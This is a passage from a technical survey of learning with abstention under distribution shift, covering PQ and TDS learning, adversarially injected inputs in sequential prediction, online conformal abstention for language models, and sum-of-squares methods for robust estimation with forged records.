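The right-hand side combines only quantities whose averages the tester compared, so its average is nearly the same on Q as on P. At every input from P, the right-hand side exceeds the disagreement by at most the gap p_up − p_low. So f̂'s rate of disagreement with f on Q exceeds its rate on P by at most the average gap plus the slack in the test. If f̂ is wrong on 1% of P and the average gap is 1%, f̂ is wrong on at most a little more than 2% of Q.

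This also improves the error bound for noisy labels. The bound of Klivans and colleagues is a constant times λ, plus ε. The new bound is the sum of λ, the lowest training error in the class, and a term of order ε.

The new test still rejects some tiny shifts, but for certain hypothesis classes a much more lenient test is enough. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give one for rules that flag a patient when all of k linear scores are high enough. They assume that P is Gaussian, that the labels are perfect and that neither label is too rare. If the learned rule also has this form and is accurate enough on P, its boundary lies close to the true one. The two rules can then disagree only near the learned boundary or very far from the center. The tester checks that few inputs from Q are in either place, which takes time polynomial in d, k and 1/ε. It accepts many distributions that are very different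 from P, including some with several peaks or heavy tails. Training takes time exponential in k⁵/ε, but a developer could train the rule once, and each hospital would only need to run the fast test.

### Removing inputs instead of rejecting the batch

For PQ learning, Goel and colleagues replaced the moment test with a filter. They require only that, for every polynomial p of degree k, the average of p² over the answered part of Q is at most a fixed multiple of its average over P. Because the averages need not match, Q may concentrate on part of P.

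If some polynomial p violates the limit, there is a cutoff τ for which the region where p² > τ has many times more probability under Q than under P. The filter abstains on that region and looks for another violation. Each region has little probability under P, so the total abstention rate on P stays low. Combined with L2 sandwiching, this filter gave the first efficient PQ learners for several classes when P is Gaussian or makes all combinations of symptoms equally likely.

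The filter helps, for example, when the learner is learning a halfspace from perfect labels. Suppose the true halfspace flags so few patients that every training label is "normal". The learner can't tell in which direction the flagged patients lie, and an opponent who knows the direction could fill Q with such patients. But because the halfspace flags so few patients, its boundary must be far from the center. The filter limits how many of the answered inputs can lie that far out in any direction, so the learner can answer "normal" every time and rarely be wrong.

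If the training data contain enough labels of both kinds, the learner can instead locate the boundary accurately and abstain only where plausible boundaries disagree. Together, the two cases give a PQ learner that runs in time d^O(log(1/ε)). If the boundary passes through the center, only the second case arises, and the running time is polynomial in both d and 1/ε. The learner also doesn't need unlabeled inputs from Q, because the region where it abstains depends only on the training data.

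### Iterative Chow Filtering

After 2024, then, TDS learning required only L1 sandwiching, while the general method for PQ learning still required L2. In May 2026, Chandrasekaran and colleagues closed this gap with Iterative Chow Filtering, which weights the polynomials by the classifier, as the Chow test does. Slightly simplified, their PQ learner has four steps:

1. Train a classifier f̂ on the labeled inputs from P by polynomial regression.
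2. Split the inputs into those that f̂ flags and those it doesn't. In either group, look for a polynomial p of degree at most k for which the average of |p| on P is tiny, about ε/R, but the average of p on the remaining inputs from Q is above ε. Inputs outside the group count as zero.
3. If no such polynomial exists, stop and answer all remaining inputs with f̂.
4. Otherwise find a cutoff τ for which the inputs in the group with |p(x)| > τ make up at least R times as large a share of Q as of P. Abstain on those from now on, and return to step 2.

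Rejectron also searches for evidence against its classifier, but it searches over hypotheses, which is usually computationally hard. The search in step 2 is over the coefficients of a polynomial, a convex optimization problem that a computer can solve efficiently.

The cutoff in step 4 always exists. The average of |p| over a population equals the area under the curve that shows the share of inputs with |p(x)| > τ for each τ. If the curve for Q were below R times the curve for P at every τ, the average on Q would be below R times the average on P, and so at most about ε. Step 2 would then not have picked this polynomial.

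The same cutoff limits the abstentions on P. Each batch the filter removes contains a fraction of Q at least R times the fraction of P it contains. No input from Q is removed twice, so the batches add up to at most 100% of Q and therefore at most 1/R of P. With R = 20, the learner abstains on at most about 5% of P. The full algorithm also has a first step that removes inputs at which some permitted polynomial takes an extreme value, but this step removes very little of P.

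Each round removes at least a fixed share of the Q sample, so the number of rounds is limited regardless of the sample size. This limit keeps the selection function simple enough that its behavior on the samples generalizes to P and Q.

To bound the errors on Q, we can reuse the inequality from the Chow test. The learner doesn't know p_low and p_up, because it doesn't know f. But it searched all polynomials of degree k, including rescaled copies of 1 − p_low and p_up, and found no violation among those that remained. So on the answered part of Q, the averages of f̂ · (1 − p_low) and (1 − f̂) · p_up are at most R times their averages on P, up to a small error. Putting this into the inequality gives

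Pr_Q[f̂ ≠ f and the learner answers] ≤ R · (Pr_P[f̂ ≠ f] + average gap) + a small error.

Suppose an opponent fills Q with ill patients whom f̂ labels "normal". For each of these patients, (1 − f̂) · p_up is at least 1, but its average on P is small. So p_up shows a violation, and the search will find p_up or another polynomial that does.

In the example with uniform distributions, the search finds nothing to remove when R is at least 2, because no region is more than twice as common under Q. The learner therefore answers the inputs that a matching test would have rejected.

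A larger R means fewer abstentions on P but a weaker limit on errors. If R is 20 and f̂ is wrong on 0.1% of P, its wrong answers make up at most about 2% of Q. With perfect labels, more training data can reduce the 0.1%, so the hospital can afford a large R. With noisy labels, the bound is

λ_Q + R · (λ_P + e) + ε,

where λ_P and λ_Q are the errors on P and Q of the hypothesis that achieves λ, and e is the error of f̂ on P. If λ_P and e are both 0.5%, R = 10 allows abstentions on 10% of P and adds 10% to the error bound on Q. With R = 20, the figures are 5% and 20%. The best balance grows like the square root of the noise, as the lower bound for PQ learning says it must.

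Tolerant TDS learning can avoid much of this loss by using the filter directly. Let A be the share of P on which the learner abstains. The share of Q on which it abstains is at least about R · A, by the choice of cutoffs, and at most A + θ if the two distributions are within θ of each other. So A is at most about θ/(R − 1), which is small even for R = 2 if the shift is small. Suppose λ_P + e and θ are both 1%. Apart from λ_Q and ε, the direct method with R = 2 has an error bound of 4%, compared with 21% at best when going through a PQ learner.

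### What the weaker condition gains

The main gain is for DNF rules, which join several conjunctions with "or". PQ learning is probably hard even for single conjunctions if P can be any distribution, but here all combinations of d symptoms are equally likely under P, and only Q is arbitrary. The table gives running times for constant error and abstention rates. Polynomial threshold rules flag an input when a polynomial is positive. Log-concave distributions include the Gaussian and the Laplace.

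| Rules | P | Best earlier PQ learner | With L1 sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNF rules of size s | uniform symptoms | d^Õ(√s) | d^O(log² s) |
| Polynomial threshold rules of degree 2 | uniform symptoms | 2^O(d) | polynomial in d |
| Polynomial threshold rules of constant degree | Gaussian | 2^poly(d) | polynomial in d |
| Combinations of a constant number of halfspaces | log-concave | none | polynomial in d |

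When s grows from 2¹⁰ to 2²⁰, √s grows by a factor of 32 and log² s by a factor of 4. The new running time for DNF rules is close to that of ordinary learning without shift. The improvement comes from a theorem by Braverman, which implies that DNF rules have L1 sandwiching polynomials whose degree is polynomial in log s. The best known degree for L2 sandwiching is polynomial in s, though L2 sandwiching polynomials of lower degree may exist.

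For halfspaces, the error bound improves but the running time doesn't. The error bounds for earlier PQ learners multiplied λ/η by an unspecified constant, which the new bound removes.

The algorithms remain far from practical. The sandwich must be accurate to about εη/8, where η is the permitted abstention rate on P. For halfspaces this requires a degree of order 1/(εη)², or about 10,000 if both rates are 10%, and the degree is in the exponent of the running time. The proof also requires P to be hypercontractive, meaning that the high moments of any low-degree polynomial are not out of proportion to its average size. Gaussian and log-concave distributions have this property, as do distributions of independent symptoms, but the learner does not check that P has it.

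Some TDS algorithms for special classes still have no PQ version, although filtering has often produced one. Chandrasekaran and colleagues leave open whether efficient PQ learning requires sandwiching polynomials. For halfspaces with perfect labels, the sandwiching degree doesn't determine the running time. Any method based on matching moments needs a degree of about 1/ε², but the running time of the algorithm of Goel and colleagues has an exponent of only order log(1/ε).

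## Do the guarantees hold when an adversary inserts inputs one at a time?

A PQ or TDS learner starts with clean training data from P and sees a batch of test inputs before it decides anything. But a hospital that must handle each scan as it arrives can learn only from the scans that have come in so far, and an adversary may have inserted some of them. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel et al.) studies this case.

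In their model, an opponent fixes a distribution D of genuine inputs and a true function from the hypothesis class. Each of T rounds then has three steps:

1. The opponent decides whether to insert an input of their choice. Otherwise, the input is a fresh independent draw from D.
2. The learner sees the input, but not where it came from, and either labels it or abstains.
3. The learner sees the correct label.

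A mistake counts against the learner on any input, but an abstention counts only if the input was genuine, in which case it is called a wrong abstention. Abstentions on inserted inputs don't count, so inserting many inputs does not by itself raise the learner's error, even if they make up most of the stream. The learner is never told which of its abstentions were wrong.

The model assumes that the true label arrives even after an abstention, as it does when a doctor reads the scan instead. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, give the example of a computer that guesses which branch a program will take and starts executing it early. If the computer abstains, it waits for the program to evaluate the condition, which reveals the right branch.

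### How an opponent defeats a learner that always answers

Suppose a learner must label every reading of a protein level between 0 and 1, and the true rule is that levels above some cutoff are abnormal. The opponent first inserts a reading of 0.5. If the learner answers "abnormal", the true label is "normal", so the cutoff is higher and the next reading is 0.75. If the learner answers "normal", the true label is "abnormal" and the next reading is 0.25. Each mistake halves the range of possible cutoffs but never empties it, so the learner can be wrong in every round. An opponent who can predict the learner's answers can choose such a cutoff in advance. If the learner guesses at random, a random cutoff still makes it wrong half the time.

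The Littlestone dimension measures how long an adversary can keep forcing mistakes. It is the greatest depth of a tree of inputs, where each input may depend on the earlier labels and each sequence of labels fits some hypothesis. Thresholds have infinite Littlestone dimension, although their VC dimension is 1.

When learning thresholds against this adversary, the learner from an earlier section that answers only outside the disagreement region makes no mistakes, and its expected number of wrong abstentions is at most about 2 ln T. Inserted readings have correct labels, so they can only narrow the gap in which the learner abstains. The adversary can choose when genuine readings arrive, but not their values.

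If the disease occurs only within one interval of protein levels, the same learner may abstain on almost everybody. Goel and colleagues show that it helps to risk a few mistakes. A learner can answer "normal" until it sees its first abnormal reading, making at most one mistake. From then on, it abstains only on readings that lie between a normal neighbor and an abnormal one. At most four genuine readings, two at each end of the interval, can lie between such neighbors. By the rank argument, the expected number of wrong abstentions is therefore at most about 4 ln T, or about 28 over 1,000 patients.

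### The level-based algorithm

This strategy depends on the shape of intervals. Goel and colleagues also give an algorithm for every class with finite VC dimension d, provided the learner knows D.

Knowing D does not let the learner simplify the problem by replacing the class with a finite list of hypotheses that approximates it well under D. Suppose the list contains the cutoffs 0.001, 0.002 and so on, and the true cutoff is 0.6205. An opponent can insert a normal reading of 0.6203 and an abnormal one of 0.6207. No cutoff on the list fits both, even though genuine readings rarely fall so close to the true cutoff.

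The algorithm instead uses D to measure how much uncertainty remains. Let V be the version space, and let ρₖ(V) be the probability that the hypotheses in V can label k fresh draws from D in every possible way. For k = 1, this is the probability of the disagreement region. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Start at level k = d, with V equal to the whole class.
2. For a new input x, split V into V₀, the hypotheses that label x as 0, and V₁, those that label it as 1. Compute ρₖ for each part.
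3. If both values are at least 0.6 · ρₖ(V), abstain.
4. Otherwise, give the label whose part has the larger value.
5. Keep only the part that matches the true label. If its ρₖ is at most 1/Tᵏ, move down to level k − 1.

Below level 1, the algorithm answers only when all remaining hypotheses agree.

Suppose genuine readings are uniform between 0 and 1, the hypotheses are intervals, and 999 evenly spaced readings have all been normal. Two fresh readings can receive every combination of labels only if they fall in the same gap, so ρ₂ is 0.001. Now a reading arrives in the middle of a gap. The label "normal" would leave ρ₂ almost unchanged, but "abnormal" would reduce it to 0.0000005, because the two fresh readings would have to fall in that gap, one on each side of the new reading. The algorithm therefore answers "normal". If that is a mistake, ρ₂ falls by a factor of 2,000, and the whole disease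 range must lie in that gap.

Goel and colleagues bound the expected number of mistakes by d² log T and the expected number of wrong abstentions by 6d. Neither bound depends on how many inputs the adversary inserts.

Each mistake at level k reduces ρₖ to less than 60% of its previous value. Since ρₖ starts at 1 or below and the level ends once ρₖ falls to 1/Tᵏ, level k allows at most about 2k ln T mistakes. The total over levels 1 to d is about d(d + 1) ln T, slightly more than the stated bound, which is best read as a rate of growth.

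For the abstentions, take k fresh inputs. If V₀ and V₁ can each label them in every way, then V can label those k inputs and x together in every way. It follows that

ρₖ(V₀) + ρₖ(V₁) ≤ ρₖ(V) + σ(x),

where σ(x) is the probability that V can label x and k fresh inputs in every way. When the algorithm abstains, the left side is at least 1.2 · ρₖ(V), so σ(x) is at least 0.2 · ρₖ(V). But a genuine x is just one more fresh input, so σ(x) averages ρₖ₊₁(V) over genuine inputs. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a nonnegative quantity can far exceed its average, the algorithm abstains on a genuine input with probability at most

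5 · ρₖ₊₁(V) / ρₖ(V).

At level k, ρₖ₊₁ in the numerator is at most 1/Tᵏ⁺¹ and ρₖ is above 1/Tᵏ, so this probability is at most 5/T. An inserted input can have a much larger σ(x), but the learner is not penalized for abstaining on it.

Goel and colleagues' bound of 6d includes the factor d because they allow for T rounds at every level. But the algorithm is at only one level at a time, so if it skips levels where ρₖ has already reached the level's limit, the expected total is at most about 5 for any d.

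They conjectured that the number of mistakes should grow like d rather than d². Blanchard and colleagues proved this by combining all levels into one measure of uncertainty,

Θ(V) = ρ₀(V) + β · ρ₁(V) + β² · ρ₂(V) + … + βᵈ · ρ_d(V),

where ρ₀ is 1 as long as any hypothesis remains. Their learner abstains if both labels would leave more than three quarters of Θ. A mistake therefore cuts Θ to three quarters or less. Since Θ starts at no more than (1 + β)ᵈ and never falls below 1, there can be at most d · ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3) mistakes. The inequality above, summed over the levels, limits the expected number of wrong abstentions to 2T/β.

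With β = T, the second bound is 2. For a million inputs and d = 10, the first bound is about 480 mistakes, compared with about 1,490 for the older, level-based algorithm. For d = 2, the older algorithm's bound is slightly better.

### What it costs not to know the distribution

These algorithms need very detailed knowledge of D, which a hospital seldom has. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, note that estimating the required probabilities directly would take a number of clean samples that grows like T to a power proportional to d.

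The learner can't reliably estimate ρ₁ from past inputs, because an adversary may have inserted some of them. If all the inputs were genuine, the learner could leave out each one in turn, check whether the other labels determine its label, and use the share of undetermined inputs as a reasonable estimate. But an adversary can insert a thousand copies of one input. Each copy determines the labels of the others, so the estimate drops toward zero while the true ρ₁ stays the same.

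Edelman and Goel prove that for some classes of VC dimension 1, the mistakes and wrong abstentions of every learner that doesn't know D add up to order √T. For T = 10,000, their example uses a tree in which every node has 100 children. The inputs are nodes, and each hypothesis flags the nodes on one path down from the root. The adversary picks a random path and divides the rounds into 100 blocks. In each block, the inputs are random children of one node on the path, and exactly one of that node's children is also on the path. One randomly chosen block contains the genuine inputs, and the adversary inserts the inputs in the other 99.

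When a child appears for the first time, the learner risks an error whether it abstains or answers. If it abstains, there is a 1 in 100 chance that the block is genuine and the abstention is wrong. If it answers "not flagged", there is at least a 1 in 100 chance of a mistake, unless the flagged child has already appeared. This situation arises in a fixed fraction of the 10,000 rounds, so the total error is of order 100. A learner that knew D could answer "not flagged" in the genuine block, abstain in all the others and make at most one mistake.

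The lower bound applies to the worst classes. For thresholds, which also have VC dimension 1, the learner that abstains in the disagreement region keeps its error near 2 ln T without knowing D.

Goel and colleagues had already shown that an error of about √T is achievable for every class of VC dimension 1. Edelman and Goel added halfspaces in the plane, with an error of about T^(2/3). In 2021, Blum and co-authors had shown that an adversary can defeat any learner of such halfspaces that must always answer, by adding many correctly labeled training examples aimed at one test input. In a stream, the same attack does little harm, because the insertions cause at most one error on the targeted input, provided the learner handles the insertions themselves well.

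Also in February 2026, Yu and Blanchard's *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* gave the first guarantee for every class with a finite VC dimension, with an error of about T^(3/4). The guarantee requires the opponent to fix all insertions in advance. The method treats every small subset of rounds as a possible set of genuine inputs and runs a version of the level-based algorithm on each. One of these subsets does contain only genuine inputs, and a voting scheme does nearly as well as the learner based on that subset. There are too many subsets for the method to be practical, so the result shows that this error is achievable in principle. Yu and Blanchard also prove that mistakes and wrong abstentions trade off. For some class of VC dimension 1, a learner that keeps its mistakes well below T^(1/4) must wrongly abstain on the order of T^(3/4) times in expectation.

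Blanchard and colleagues then reduced the error to order √(dT), which matches the lower bound up to a constant. Their learner computes a total instead of estimating ρₖ. For each set of k past inputs that could still have any combination of labels, given the labels of all the other past inputs, it adds βᵏ to the total. Copies of an old input don't raise or lower this total.

One more example raises the total by at most a factor of 1 + β, while a mistake cuts it to three quarters or less. The total never falls below 1, so mistakes can't be frequent. If we moved each past input in turn to the end of the stream, the learner would abstain on at most about 2d/β of them. The genuine inputs are exchangeable, so the learner abstains on the i-th one with probability at most about 2d/(βi). With d = 1, β = 0.01 and 10,000 inputs, this gives at most 334 mistakes and about 1,000 expected wrong abstentions.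 A refined version gives more weight to older inputs, which removes a logarithmic factor from the bound on wrong abstentions.

This proof doesn't need independent draws. The opponent may even choose the genuine inputs, as long as they arrive in random order. The insertions must not depend on the genuine inputs, because otherwise the genuine inputs may not be exchangeable once we fix the insertions. Yu and Blanchard, and later Blanchard and colleagues, have guarantees against an adaptive opponent, who reacts to what has happened so far, but only for classes with additional structure, such as linear classifiers. The table ignores constants and logarithmic factors when D is unknown.

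| Is D known? | Class | Opponent | Combined error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | VC dimension d | adaptive | d log T | Blanchard and colleagues |
| No | VC dimension 1 | adaptive | √T | Goel and colleagues |
| No | halfspaces in the plane | adaptive | T^(2/3) | Edelman and Goel |
| No | linear classifiers with p measurements | adaptive | p⁵√T | Blanchard and colleagues |
| No | VC dimension d | fixed in advance | √(dT) | Blanchard and colleagues |

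### How far the analogy with testable learning goes

Goel and colleagues draw an analogy between abstaining and testing, in which making few mistakes corresponds to soundness and making few wrong abstentions corresponds to completeness. The analogy is closest when the learner uses a distribution it assumes to be D. If that assumption is wrong, the bound on mistakes still holds, because the argument about shrinking uncertainty works for any distribution used to compute ρₖ, but the bound on wrong abstentions fails. A tester-learner pair is likewise sound for all data but complete only for the target distribution.

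However, testing for halfspaces is only a way to save computing time, while the level-based algorithm tests to deal with a shortage of information. Its analysis ignores computing time, and Goel and colleagues leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm works for halfspaces in their model, even when D is Gaussian.

They also assume that every label is correct, and ordinary testable learning is trivial in that case. One wrong label can remove the true function from V, and then the bound on mistakes no longer applies.

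The online learner also abstains only on single inputs and never rejects a data set. For batch learning, Blanchard and colleagues cite a recent proof by Patel and co-authors that PQ learning, which abstains on single inputs, and TDS learning, which can reject a whole data set, are equivalent when the learner assumes nothing about the distributions.

### Online conformal methods

Conformal prediction also relies on exchangeability, and Goel and colleagues suggest looking for a connection. However, the conformal methods designed for changing streams need neither a fixed distribution nor a hypothesis class, but they control only long-run averages.

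In 2021 Gibbs and Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the tolerated error after every outcome. For a target α and a step size γ, the rule is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ · (α − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the prediction set missed the true label and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.009, which makes later sets larger, and a hit raises it by 0.001.

If αₜ falls below 0, the prediction set contains every label and can't miss, so αₜ rises again. If αₜ exceeds 1, the set is empty and always misses, so αₜ falls. It therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T rounds shows that the total change in αₜ equals γ times the difference between the target number of misses, αT, and the actual number. If γ = 0.01 and αₜ starts at 0.1, that change is at most 0.91. The share of misses is therefore within 9.1 percentage points of the 10% target after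 1,000 rounds and within 0.91 points after 10,000, for any sequence of inputs and labels.

The average is a poor guide to any particular stretch of inputs. If a new scanner makes every prediction set miss until αₜ has dropped from 0.1 to 0.01, the hospital gets ten misses in a row.

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) applies a similar idea to language models. In each round, the method draws a confidence threshold at random from a finite list, with probabilities it updates as it learns. If the model's confidence in its answer reaches the threshold, the user sees the answer and marks it right or wrong. Otherwise, the user sees "I don't know", and the method gets no feedback on whether the answer was right.

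For a target selective risk α, the method assigns a loss of 0 to a right answer, λ/(1 + λ) to a wrong one and (1 + λα)/(1 + λ) to an abstention. The loss for an abstention is therefore (α + 1/λ) times the loss for a wrong answer, so this is a rescaled version of Chow's loss with c slightly above the target risk.

One reaction reveals the loss of many thresholds. If the model answered with a confidence of 0.8, every threshold up to 0.8 would have led to the same answer. If it abstained at a confidence of 0.5, every threshold above 0.5 would also have led it to abstain. Lee and colleagues use this to bound the regret, which is the method's total loss minus that of the best fixed threshold in hindsight. With H thresholds and T inputs, the expected regret is of order √(T ln H), compared with √(TH ln H) for a learner that uses only the loss of the threshold it drew. For 1,000 thresholds, the difference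 is a factor of about 32.

To get from regret to selective risk, compare the method with a threshold so high that it always abstains. The method's total loss can exceed that threshold's by at most the regret. Rearranging this gives

wrong answers − α · answers ≤ (answers + (1 + λ) · regret) / λ.

Suppose there are 10,000 questions, λ is 100 and the regret is 200. If the model answers 5,000 questions, it gives at most 252 more wrong answers than the target allows, so its error rate exceeds the target by at most about 5 percentage points. If it answers only 500, the limit is 207 extra wrong answers, or about 41 points. Lee and colleagues state that the excess risk shrinks like 1/√T, but this holds only if the answer rate doesn't shrink toward zero.

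Lee and colleagues tested the method with GPT-5.4 and LLaMA 3.1 on questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and on simulated conversations between two dialogue agents. The streams included independent questions, distribution shifts, interactive conversations and adversarial sequences. They report that the method controlled the selective risk while abstaining at a reasonably low rate. With human users, the guarantee would limit the share of answers that users mark as wrong, so it wouldn't cover errors they don't notice.

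These methods don't limit abstentions on genuine inputs, which matters if an adversary can send many inputs. Suppose the spammer from the first section sends copies of one image that the model misclassifies with 99% confidence, until they make up half of everything it receives. A single confidence threshold must then rise above 99% to keep the selective risk at 10%, so the model also abstains on most genuine images. In the setting of Goel and colleagues, the learner can use the first copy's true label to classify all the later ones, so the attack causes at most one mistake. But this requires a hypothesis class of finite VC dimension that contains the true function, which Lee and colleagues don't assume.

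## What do sum-of-squares methods certify, and how does that bear on abstention?

The opponents in the previous section insert test inputs, but every label the learner sees is correct. Sum-of-squares (SoS) methods deal with an opponent who tampers with the training data. Suppose a forger inspects all 1,000 patient records the hospital has collected and replaces ten of his choice with invented ones. The hospital knows that a share ε of its records, here 1%, may be forged, but not which ones. It still wants estimates close to those the original records would have given.

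If the hospital measures a single protein, one forged reading with a value of a billion ruins the average but barely moves the median. With many proteins, taking the median of each one separately is not enough, because forged records with high values of every protein can shift each median by about 0.0125 standard deviations. For 1,000 independent proteins, these shifts combine into an error of about 0.4, and the error grows with the number of proteins.

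The Tukey median, a multidimensional version of the median, has an error of order ε in any dimension. But computing it is NP-hard, and the best known algorithms take time exponential in the number of measurements (Hopkins and Li, 2017, *Mixture Models, Robustness, and Sum of Squares Proofs*).

### What a sum-of-squares proof looks like

A bound on the moments of the data limits how far a few records can pull the average, but the bound has to hold in every direction. A direction here is a weighted score such as a·x₁ + b·x₂, with a² + b² = 1. Suppose two independent measurements are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The fourth moment of the score is then a⁴ + 6a²b² + b⁴, and

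2(a² + b²)² − (a⁴ + 6a²b² + b⁴) = (a² − b²)².

The right-hand side is never negative and a² + b² is 1, so the fourth moment is at most 2. This line is an SoS proof of degree 4, and it applies to infinitely many directions at once. More general SoS proofs can also assume that certain expressions are nonnegative and multiply them by sums of squares.

A computer can search for such proofs. In the example, the relevant products are a², ab and b². Each way of writing the left-hand side as a quadratic expression in these products corresponds to a symmetric 3 × 3 matrix, and the left-hand side is a sum of squares exactly when one of these matrices has no negative eigenvalue. Semidefinite programming finds such a matrix, or shows that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the matrix. But the matrix grows quickly with the number of measurements. Ten measurements give 55 products, while 1,000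 give 500,500 and therefore a matrix with about 250 billion entries.

If there is no proof, the search can produce a pseudoexpectation, a rule that assigns a number to every polynomial up to the chosen degree, as if it were averaging over directions. The rule is linear, assigns 1 to the constant 1, and assigns a nonnegative number to every square. Actual averages have these properties, but so do some rules that aren't averages over any set of directions. Any inequality with an SoS proof of low enough degree also holds for pseudoexpectations, because the proof uses only these properties.

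Some true bounds have no SoS proof. A theorem David Hilbert proved in 1888 implies that this can happen for fourth moments with four or more measurements. A looser bound always has an SoS proof, but the bound may be too loose to be useful.

### From certified moments to the mean

The hospital could look for 990 records whose fourth moment about their own average is at most 3 in every direction, the value for a standard Gaussian. Any 990 records that meet this condition give a good estimate, even if some of them are forged.

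To see why, take a group that makes up a share p of a data set, and suppose that its average lies a distance t from the overall average in some direction. The group contributes at least p·t⁴ to the fourth moment in that direction. If the fourth moment is at most 3, then t ≤ (3/p)^(1/4), so removing the group moves the average by at most

p·t / (1 − p) ≤ 3^(1/4) · p^(3/4) / (1 − p).

At most ten of the 990 chosen records are forged, so at least 980 are genuine. Keeping only 980 genuine records removes 1/99 of the chosen set and moves its average by at most 0.042 standard deviations. These 980 are 98% of the original 1,000 records. If the original records satisfy the same moment bound, their average differs from that of the 980 by at most 0.071 standard deviations, so the estimate is within about 0.11 standard deviations of the original average.

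This holds in every direction, including the direction of the error, so the bound doesn't grow with the number of proteins. In general, the error is of order ε^(3/4), which is about 0.03 for ε = 1%, ignoring constants. With a bound on second moments only, the same argument gives order √ε, or 0.1. Sampling error adds to this and depends on the number of proteins, but more records reduce it.

The argument doesn't yet give a practical algorithm. There are about 10²³ ways to leave out ten of 1,000 records. Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues (2024) point out in *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* that finding the direction with the largest fourth moment is probably hard even for a single subset. Hopkins and Li avoid both searches with a semidefinite program. It has a variable wᵢ for each record, and the constraint wᵢ² = wᵢ forces wᵢ to be 0 or 1.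 Other constraints fix the size of the subset and require an SoS proof of its moment bound.

Solving these constraints exactly would again be hard, so the program computes a pseudoexpectation that satisfies them. The argument about groups uses only simple inequalities with low-degree SoS proofs, so its conclusion also holds for the pseudoexpectation. The algorithm can then estimate the mean from the pseudoexpectation without finding an actual subset.

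In the same year, Kothari and Steurer (2017), in *Outlier-robust moment-estimation via sum-of-squares*, instead framed the problem as finding the distribution closest to the corrupted sample among all those with suitably bounded moments. Their method also estimates higher moments, and its error matches the lower bounds for the distributions they consider.

Certifying higher moments reduces the error further, up to a point. With moments up to order t, the error bound is of order √t · ε^(1 − 1/t). For ε = 1%, this expression equals 0.063 at t = 4, 0.050 at t = 8 and 0.053 at t = 16. It is smallest at about t = 9, so certifying moments beyond that doesn't help. The number of records required grows like a power of d^t, where d is the number of measurements. Diakonikolas and colleagues cite evidence that any efficient algorithm with an error of order ε^(1 − 1/t) needs at least d^Ω(t) records,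 though a slow algorithm could achieve that error with a number proportional to d.

The semidefinite programs are also very large. *SoS Degree Reduction with Applications to Clustering and Robust Moment Estimation* (2021) describes earlier work on extracting faster algorithms from SoS proofs. These algorithms use the same information about high moments but compute eigenvalues or eigenvectors instead of solving a large program.

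### Regression with forged records

The hospital may want to use its measurements to predict an outcome, such as the number of days until a patient recovers. Ordinary regression picks the linear function with the lowest average squared error. *Efficient Algorithms for Outlier-Robust Regression* (Klivans, Kothari and Meka, 2018) gave the first polynomial-time method for regression when a forger may change both the measurements and the outcomes in a share η of the records.

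Searching again for the 1 − η fraction of the records that a linear function fits best can yield a function that fits those records well but is wrong for the population. Suppose 99% of patients receive no drug, 1% receive one dose, and the forger replaces the records of all the treated patients. The remaining records contain no information about the drug's effect, so no algorithm can recover it, and the squared error can be arbitrarily large.

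Klivans and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the inputs are hypercontractive, meaning that in every direction the fourth moment is at most a fixed multiple of the square of the second moment. For a Gaussian with mean 0, this multiple is 3. In the drug example, the dose's second and fourth moments are both 0.01, so the multiple is 0.01/0.0001 = 100. The theorem requires η to be below a constant divided by this multiple, so it allows far fewer forgeries here than for Gaussian inputs.

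Under this assumption, the squared error of the result exceeds that of the best linear function by a term of order √η that also depends on the size of the best function's errors. If some linear function fits the genuine data perfectly, the error shrinks to zero as the amount of data grows, despite the forgeries. Klivans and colleagues prove that no method can improve on √η by more than a constant factor under the same assumptions.

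The proof shows that if a linear function fits one distribution well, it also fits any hypercontractive distribution within statistical distance η of that one. This argument also has a low-degree SoS proof. Several linear functions may fit the data almost equally well, so the algorithm outputs their average under the pseudoexpectation. Squared error is convex, so the average function's error is at most the average of the individual functions' errors.

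### When most of the data are bad

If 90% of the records are forged, no algorithm can be sure of finding the mean of the genuine ones, because the forger could invent nine fake populations, each as large and as plausible as the real one. In list-decodable learning, the algorithm therefore outputs a short list of candidate means, at least one of which must be close to the true mean. If α is the share of genuine records, the list's length is of order 1/α.

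With certified moments up to order t, at least one candidate on the list is within O(√t · α^(−1/t)) standard deviations of the true mean. Ignoring constant factors, for α = 1% this is about 6.3 at t = 4 and 5.0 at t = 8, compared with 10 for the earlier bound of √(1/α). These errors are large, but the list can still be useful if the fake populations are far from the real one, because the hospital could then pick the right candidate by verifying a few records by hand.

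The list resembles a conformal prediction set, since both contain a right answer among several possibilities. But the list contains possible means of a population, whereas the prediction set contains possible labels for one patient. The hospital could have a list of 100 possible means and still not know which patients to refer to a doctor.

Hopkins and Li use the same idea to sort unlabeled data into clusters, since each cluster is a subset with bounded moments. For k round Gaussian clusters, earlier efficient algorithms needed the centers to be about k^(1/4) standard deviations apart. Hopkins and Li reduced this to k^γ for any fixed γ > 0, although a smaller γ makes the algorithm slower. With 10,000 clusters, going from an exponent of 1/4 to 1/8 lowers the required distance from about 10 standard deviations to about 3.2.

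### Which distributions have certificates

All these methods need a bound on the moments to have an SoS proof, not just to be true. Until 2024, researchers could show this only for certain kinds of data, such as independent measurements with light tails or distributions that look the same in every direction, and real protein levels are rarely like that.

Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that every subgaussian distribution has such certificates. A distribution is subgaussian if its moments in every direction grow no faster than those of a Gaussian, up to a scale factor s. Their theorem gives a constant C, the same for all dimensions and all subgaussian distributions, such that for every even m,

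(C·s·√m)^m · ‖v‖^m − (the m-th moment in direction v)

is a sum of squares. Here v is the vector of weights and ‖v‖ is its length. The certified bound thus has the same form as the true one, with a larger constant.

Many researchers had expected the opposite, partly because of a hardness result. If a standard conjecture about graphs holds, then for any fixed number of moments, some distributions have Gaussian-like bounds on all those moments but no useful certificate for the fourth moment. The two results are compatible because a subgaussian distribution has bounds on its moments of every order, not just a fixed number of them.

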